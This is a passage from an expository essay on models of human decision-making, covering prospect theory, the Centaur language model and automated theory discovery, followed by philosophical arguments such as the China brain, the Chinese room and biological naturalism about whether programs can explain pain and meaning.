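Most comparisons between models have used gambles. Suppose somebody offers you a coin toss in which you win $150 on heads and lose $100 on tails. Expected utility theory multiplies how useful the money from each outcome would be to you by the outcome's probability, then adds the results. If you have $20,000 in the bank, an extra dollar is nearly as useful to you at $20,150 as at $19,900, so any ordinary utility curve favours the toss, which gains you $25 on average.

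Prospect theory counts only the gain and the loss, as it did with the lives in the rare-disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of the value function was

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Winning $150 is then worth 82.2 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. Half of each gives 41.1 − 64.7 = −23.6, so the theory predicts that you will turn the toss down, as many people would. The full theory also weights probabilities, treating a 1% chance of winning as if it were about 5.5%, which helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets. It has the form Collins complains about, a rational model with corrections. But it makes few corrections and uses the same numbers for every gamble, so evidence can show it to be wrong.

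A heuristic uses less information. One heuristic is to pick the option whose worst outcome is better, which means refusing the toss. At the other extreme, a neural network contains no theory of choice. Training adjusts its many internal connections until its outputs match what people chose.

| | Toss: win $150 or lose $100 | $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92 |
|---|---|---|
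| Expected utility | Accept | Gamble |
| Prospect theory | Refuse | Gamble |
| Better worst outcome | Refuse | Take the $27 |
| Neural network | Depends on its training data | Depends on its training data |

The second problem comes from a real experiment. Neither gamble separates all the models, so a fair contest needs a great many of them.

### Ten thousand gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. The largest earlier set had fewer than 300. They fitted each model to about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. To put the classic theories in their best possible form, they had a neural network find the utility curve, or the value and probability curves, that best fitted people's choices.

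| Model | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, best curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, best curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.8% |

The gap between the best network and a theory that is nearly 300 years old is less than four points. It looks bigger on a finer measure, the share of people who chose each gamble. Prospect theory was typically off by about 14 percentage points, and the mixture by about 11. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory.

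Most of the network's advantage came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Expected utility and prospect theory both rule this out because they value each gamble separately. Peterson and colleagues tried to get the same advantage in a form people can understand with the mixture of theories. It combines two value curves, one treating gains and losses alike and one giving losses more weight, with two ways of treating probabilities, one taking them at face value and one inflating small ones. Small networks take both gambles as input and set the blend, mainly from how good, how bad and how varied the payoffs are.

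So loss aversion shows up in some problems and hardly at all in others. The model predicts when each correction will apply, which answers part of Collins's complaint. But the rule it uses is inside a network, and the corrections themselves are the old ones.

With only as much data as earlier studies had, the networks predicted choices less accurately than theories devised by people. Psychologists' theories may be simple partly because nobody had enough data to justify more complicated ones. The networks' advantage also shrinks when the models have to predict individuals' choices, where the mixture's average squared error was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory.

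### One model for 160 experiments

Gambling is a small part of what people do. In *Centaur* (2024, published in revised form in Nature in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover a much wider range of behaviour with a single model. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, covering more than ten million choices by 60,092 people. They then took Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further to predict the choices. The resulting model, also called Centaur, was only 0.15% larger than the original.

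Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data had been left out of its training. The score for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, and the specialist models that psychologists had built for particular tasks averaged 0.56. This means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialist models. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialist model in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared. Llama without the extra training on the experiments averaged 0.58, strikingly close to the specialist models.

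Centaur also did well on some new tasks. Its training data included a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still beat the specialist model when the story was about flying carpets. After training on versions of another game with two options, it also beat a specialist on a version with three, but that specialist was easy to beat (it scored 0.98 against Centaur's 0.42, where lower is better).

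Specialist models fare better on gambles. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller language model the way Centaur was trained, using data Peterson's group collected. Its predictions were typically off by about 12 points, which is better than prospect theory but slightly worse than the mixture of theories. The comparison is rough because the test problems differed.

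### What the critics found

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text Centaur received on the four tasks where it had done best. They deleted the instructions in one version, replaced them with an order always to answer "J" in another, and removed everything except the person's earlier answers in a third. Centaur did worse in all three versions. It still beat the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the earlier answers.

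The last result is the most damaging, because it means much of Centaur's success can come from habits such as repeating or alternating answers. The "J" test is less convincing, since the text still showed that the participant had often pressed other keys, and a good predictor would expect them to keep ignoring the instruction. Liu and Ding don't think their results refute the general approach.

Centaur usually predicts one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Producing a whole run of choices without them is harder. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks and found that Centaur behaved much like people, but Musslick (2025) reports that its behaviour diverges from people's. For Musslick, a simulated participant has to reproduce the patterns found in experiments, but it doesn't have to explain anything, just as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling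 how they fold. Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

Other critics object to Centaur even when its predictions succeed. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues point out that a theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that get easier to recall as time passes. Centaur's method rules out very little, because the same training would probably fit data from creatures whose memories did improve with time. Epicycles had the same weakness, since an astronomer can reproduce almost any orbit with enough circles. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers's group, adds that even a perfect imitation of people would leave psychologists unsure what they had learned.

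Marcel Binz partly agreed, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for such theories.

### Programs that write the theory

His group has shown how such a benchmark might work. In one of the 160 experiments, people chose between two products after seeing which experts approved of each and how reliable each expert was. The researchers asked another language model to describe people's strategy in words, then turned its description into a formula. On a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed, and found that people had often sided with one reliable expert against a majority. A revised formula that allowed for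 this scored 71.7. At least on this task, a rule that can be stated in one sentence did about as well as a network with 70 billion parameters.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, automated the whole cycle on the same kind of task. In each round of their system, AutoCog:

1. Language models design an experiment on which two theories, each written as a short program, disagree.
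2. The system recruits people online and runs the experiment.
3. It compares each program's choices with theirs.
4. A language model revises or replaces the weaker theory.

After five rounds and 250 participants, the best theory gave each product the score

$$\sum_i v_i^{\,\gamma}\, r_i$$

where *v* is an expert's reliability, *r* is 1 if the expert approves and 0 if not, and γ is a number that differs from person to person. Suppose that an expert who is right 90% of the time approves of product A, and that experts who are right 80% and 70% of the time approve of product B. If γ is 0, every expert counts equally and B wins by 2 to 1. If γ is 1, B wins by 1.5 to 0.9. If γ is 5, A wins by 0.59 to 0.50, which is also what take-the-best recommends. Three rival strategies have become three settings of one formula, and this is the sort of simplification Collins was asking for. No setting is the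 correct program with the others as faulty copies, so anyone who wants to call a person's γ a bug needs a reason from outside the model.

On an older study that AutoCog had not used, the formula's predictions were typically off by about 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the best of the established strategies and 28 for take-the-best. A second run, with graded ratings, produced the theory that a step from 0 to 1 matters more to people than a step from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues tested this on 100 new people after publishing their predictions. When the two options had equal advantages at different ends of the scale, people chose the one with the advantage at the low end 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another predicted difference was in the right direction but tiny, at 77.4% against 74.5%.

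Similar methods work for learning. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs that predict how three species learn from rewards. For each species, the programs beat the best handwritten models. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human modellers would normally make, since a program can predict well and still be an implausible account of a mind. Most of these studies compare their programs with older handwritten models rather than large networks, so it is unclear how often a short program can predict as well as Centaur.

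### What a win would show

Prospect theory can predict people's choices well even when they don't seem to be using it. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026), 2,640 people played a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. A promotion might raise the first customer's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or the second's from 5% to 10%. Prospect theory predicted the choices well when the researchers applied it to the probabilities of making no sales, one sale or two. But half the participants never saw those probabilities and would have had to work them out. Showing them to the other half changed their choices substantially, which is hard to explain if people were calculating the probabilities anyway. Those who didn't see them seem to have looked mainly at how likely each customer was to buy after the promotion and at the size of the increase.

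So prospect theory's success shows that people depart from expected utility in a regular way that a few parameters can summarise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a four-parameter version of the theory to both people and language models, and found that people's attitudes to risk and probability were similar to those of most of the models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that such agreement can't establish a shared mechanism, and finds that people and language models respond to different features of a choice.

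When a neural network predicts best, its accuracy shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable from the information it received. If a short rule predicts as well as the network, there is probably little left on that task for the rule to explain. If the rule does worse, a theorist knows which choices to examine. A shop or pension fund that only wants forecasts may need nothing more than the network, as long as next year's customers face choices like this year's.

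Readable programs are more definite hypotheses, but several may fit the same choices, as with the puzzle errors. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) names this as a key problem for automated search, and the experts' ratings are a simple example. Someone who uses take-the-best stops at the most reliable expert who prefers one product. Someone with a γ of 10 considers every expert but gives the best one so much weight that the rest hardly matter, so the two would nearly always buy the same things. To tell them apart, an experimenter could cover the ratings, make people click to uncover them, and see whether they uncover them all.

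## What a program description leaves out of experience and meaning

Suppose a short, readable program predicted every one of the woman's trips back to her front door. It might represent her unease as a quantity that rises as she walks away and triggers her return once it gets high enough. To her, the unease feels horrible, and it is about a lock. Philosophers disagree about whether any program, however accurate, could explain either fact.

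### What programs explain well

Most adults can repeat back about seven random digits after hearing them once. A mental store with only a few slots, each holding one familiar unit, would explain this limit. It would also explain why 1-0-6-6-1-9-4-5 is easy for anyone who recognises two dates in it, since the dates fill two slots instead of eight.

Program descriptions are also good at explaining why a brain injury can remove one ability and spare another. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hardly remember new events, yet over several days he got steadily better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. A program that stores events and skills in separate parts would explain this.

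A program can also describe much of pain, including how nerves detect damage, how a hand jerks away from a stove, how a child learns to avoid the stove and how she tells her mother about it. One of these functions can be lost while others remain, as with Molaison's two kinds of memory. Certain brain injuries cause a rare condition called pain asymbolia, in which people say that a pinprick is painful but don't seem to mind it and may not pull away. The dispute is about whether a complete description of these functions would also explain why the pinprick hurts.

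### A nation that runs a mind

Functionalists hold that it would, because they define pain by its causes and effects. Ned Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, shows how such a definition works with a toy theory:

1. Skin damage causes pain. Pain makes people worry and say "ouch". Worry makes them wrinkle their brows.
2. Replace the words "pain" and "worry" with blanks, and keep the rest.
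3. A person is in pain if they are in the first of two states, where skin damage causes the first state, the first state causes both "ouch" and the second state, and the second state causes a wrinkled brow.

The result defines pain without mentioning pain or any other mental state. But one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states that cause one another in this way, and it would feel nothing. A functionalist can answer that the toy theory is too simple, and that a full scientific psychology would not count the machine as being in pain.

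Block's next example therefore allows functionalists as full a theory as they like. He imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head, where signals from the sense organs switch on lights and buttons work the muscles. Little men inside the head each handle one entry in the table that describes your mind. One man, for example, waits until the card showing the current state reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, a billion of them, who communicate by radio and read the current state off satellites. For an hour they run your program, and the body does whatever you would do, such as yelling when somebody treads on its foot. Functionalism implies that the whole system is then in pain, and Block thinks there is serious doubt about that.

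A billion people would be far too few to handle one entry each in the machine table, since a machine with only 100 on-off parts has about 10³⁰ possible states. Block could instead have each person imitate about 86 neurons. He says his argument needs only that such a system is possible in principle.

Hilary Putnam had already tried to exclude cases like this by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can be made of parts that could feel pain themselves. Block answers with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. You settle in their part of the universe and eat food made of these ships, and after a few years your body consists mostly of them. Your synapses work as before, so presumably you still feel pain.

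Block agrees that a brain, a "hunk of quivering gray stuff", seems no more plausible as something that has feelings than a crowd of little men. But we know that we have brains and that we have feelings, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a nation organised to imitate a person. Its yells aren't evidence of pain, because its organisers set it up to yell when you would. This supports doubt that the nation has feelings, but doesn't prove that it has none. Someone with good independent reasons to be a functionalist could accept a nation in pain as a surprising discovery.

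### Whether anything remains to explain

Many functionalists reply that once somebody has explained everything pain does, nothing about pain is left to explain. People used to think that living things contained a vital force, because no mechanism seemed able to grow, heal or reproduce. Biologists explained these abilities one by one, and the sense that life itself was still unexplained faded. David Chalmers objects that the vitalists were puzzled by what living things do, so explaining that was enough, but an explanation of everything pain does seems to leave open why it hurts.

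The functionalist can add that the nation would produce the same objection, because it runs your program. If you would insist that your pain is more than its causes and effects, so would the nation. The program therefore explains why people believe that something has been left out. That doesn't make the belief false, since true beliefs have causes too, but an outsider can't use people's insistence to show that they have something the nation lacks.

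One argument for functionalism starts from a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal just as the old ones did, so her behaviour never changes. If she lost her capacity for pain, it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade while she complained of toothache exactly as before. Both seem strange, so supporters conclude that she would still feel pain with a silicon brain.

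The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects the objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Block has pointed out that the argument assumes its conclusion. If pain depends on living cells, it would fade as they were replaced, and the woman might not notice. The silicon parts may also be impossible to make. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads straight through cell membranes, and some of their firing seems to protect them from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A part that did all this would be close to being a living cell. These objections greatly weaken the argument, though they don't show that silicon can't feel.

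### Symbols and what they stand for

The woman's unease is also about something, and the best-known argument that programs can't explain this is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so.

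Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

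The "systems reply" is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the scraps of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rules and works outdoors, so that the entire system is inside him. He would still understand no Chinese, so he thinks nothing in him would.

That last step is doubtful, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. Your immune system can distinguish viruses you have never heard of. Searle objects that if we credit the rules in his head with understanding, we must credit his stomach with it too, since it also takes in and processes things. But a stomach can't answer questions about hamburgers, so defenders of the reply can tell the two apart. Searle would say that good answers prove nothing, because whether they are enough is the point in dispute. The room makes it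 hard to believe that the system understands, but it doesn't rule it out.

According to the "robot reply" to Searle's Chinese room argument, the symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the computer sat inside a robot that could see, cook and eat, its symbol for a hamburger would have something to do with hamburgers. In response, Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of his symbols now come from a camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs, but he can't tell which, and they all still mean nothing to him. He also points out that anyone who says links to the world supply the meaning has conceded that the program alone doesn't.

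Block agrees that some mental states depend on more than a person's internal organisation. He cites an argument by Putnam and Kripke about a planet where the liquid in the rivers seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Your double there might run the same program as you, but he would have no beliefs about water, because he has never had any contact with it. (Kripke's argument against functionalism makes a similar point about which function a machine computes.)

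To diagnose a program's error as a false belief, we have to know what its parts represent. The simulated cooks who kept washing their hands had a false belief only because one number in the simulation stood for the chance that washing works. Without that interpretation, the number is neither true nor false, and the program can loop forever without being mistaken about anything.

### A body that has to stay alive

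Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he counted brains as machines. He held that thought depends on the brain's causal powers, much as making milk depends on the chemistry of lactation, but he left scientists to find out which powers matter. Seth has tried to narrow them down. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

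Seth doubts that brains separate software from hardware, partly because they use very little energy. Keeping the two separate takes energy, because the hardware must constantly make sure that each 1 stays a 1. He also argues that an ordinary computer program fixes only the order of its steps, while what a brain does may depend on exact timing.

The positive part of Seth's argument starts from the idea that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body, and they serve mainly to keep it within the limits it needs to survive. Seth thinks this is why emotions and moods feel good or bad, whereas visual experiences have shapes and positions. If pain works the same way, it feels bad because it is part of how a body looks after itself. In living things, this self-maintenance extends to single cells, which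 continually rebuild themselves, whereas a computer does not maintain itself in this way.

A patient under a general anaesthetic is alive, and her cells keep maintaining themselves, but the surgeon's knife doesn't hurt her, so being alive can't be the whole explanation of experience. Seth accepts that some living things may not be conscious, and he leaves open what distinguishes those that are. He mentions a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.

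Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, an invited commentary on Seth's article, agrees that consciousness depends on biology but thinks Seth is wrong to base so much on prediction. A male funnel-web spider could spend his whole life in his den, where little would surprise him, but he would never mate. A coral releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and never finds out whether the timing was right. Action often serves ends unrelated to making sensory input more predictable. If that is right, Seth's conclusion may still hold, but he loses much of his explanation of why a living body should feel anything.

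Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* is also sympathetic but raises a more general difficulty. Engineers are already building some of the features Seth mentions into machines, such as chips that work in continuous time. Biological naturalists must either accept that such machines might soon count as alive or keep falling back on features machines don't yet have. Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms able to feel pain. This would exclude any artificial system that can't be made without a formal description. It would also mean that no mathematical theory could state what pain depends on, which seems a serious drawback.

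*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. These objections weaken Seth's positive case more than his negative one. He has good reasons to doubt that a brain's workings can be copied into any material, but he hasn't yet shown which of those workings gives rise to feelings such as pain.

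### Simulating pain and being in pain

Searle points out that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn the neighbourhood down, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reply that it depends on what is being simulated. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, because a hurricane consists of moving air and water. But a program that simulates a pocket calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2, so it is a calculator. Digital money is likewise real money. Searle's fire example therefore doesn't show whether a mind is more like a hurricane or a calculator.

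Seth, who co-wrote that paper, had made a similar distinction in his own article. He thinks that a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is broadly a matter of what a system can do. He doesn't think the same follows for consciousness.

| Would a simulation have the real thing? | Computational functionalists | Searle | Seth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing sums | Yes | It gets the answers, but the numbers mean nothing to it | Yes |
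| Understanding a story | Yes, with the right program | No | It can mimic some uses of language, by very different means from a person's |
| Feeling pain | Yes, with the right program | No | Probably not |

All three can still use programs to study pain. Searle had no objection to using computers to test theories of the mind, and a weather simulation can predict rain without producing any. Some people feel pain in a leg that a surgeon has amputated, and a program might show how this pain arises and how to stop it. But doctors treat such pain because it hurts, and Searle and Seth doubt that the program would explain why it hurts.
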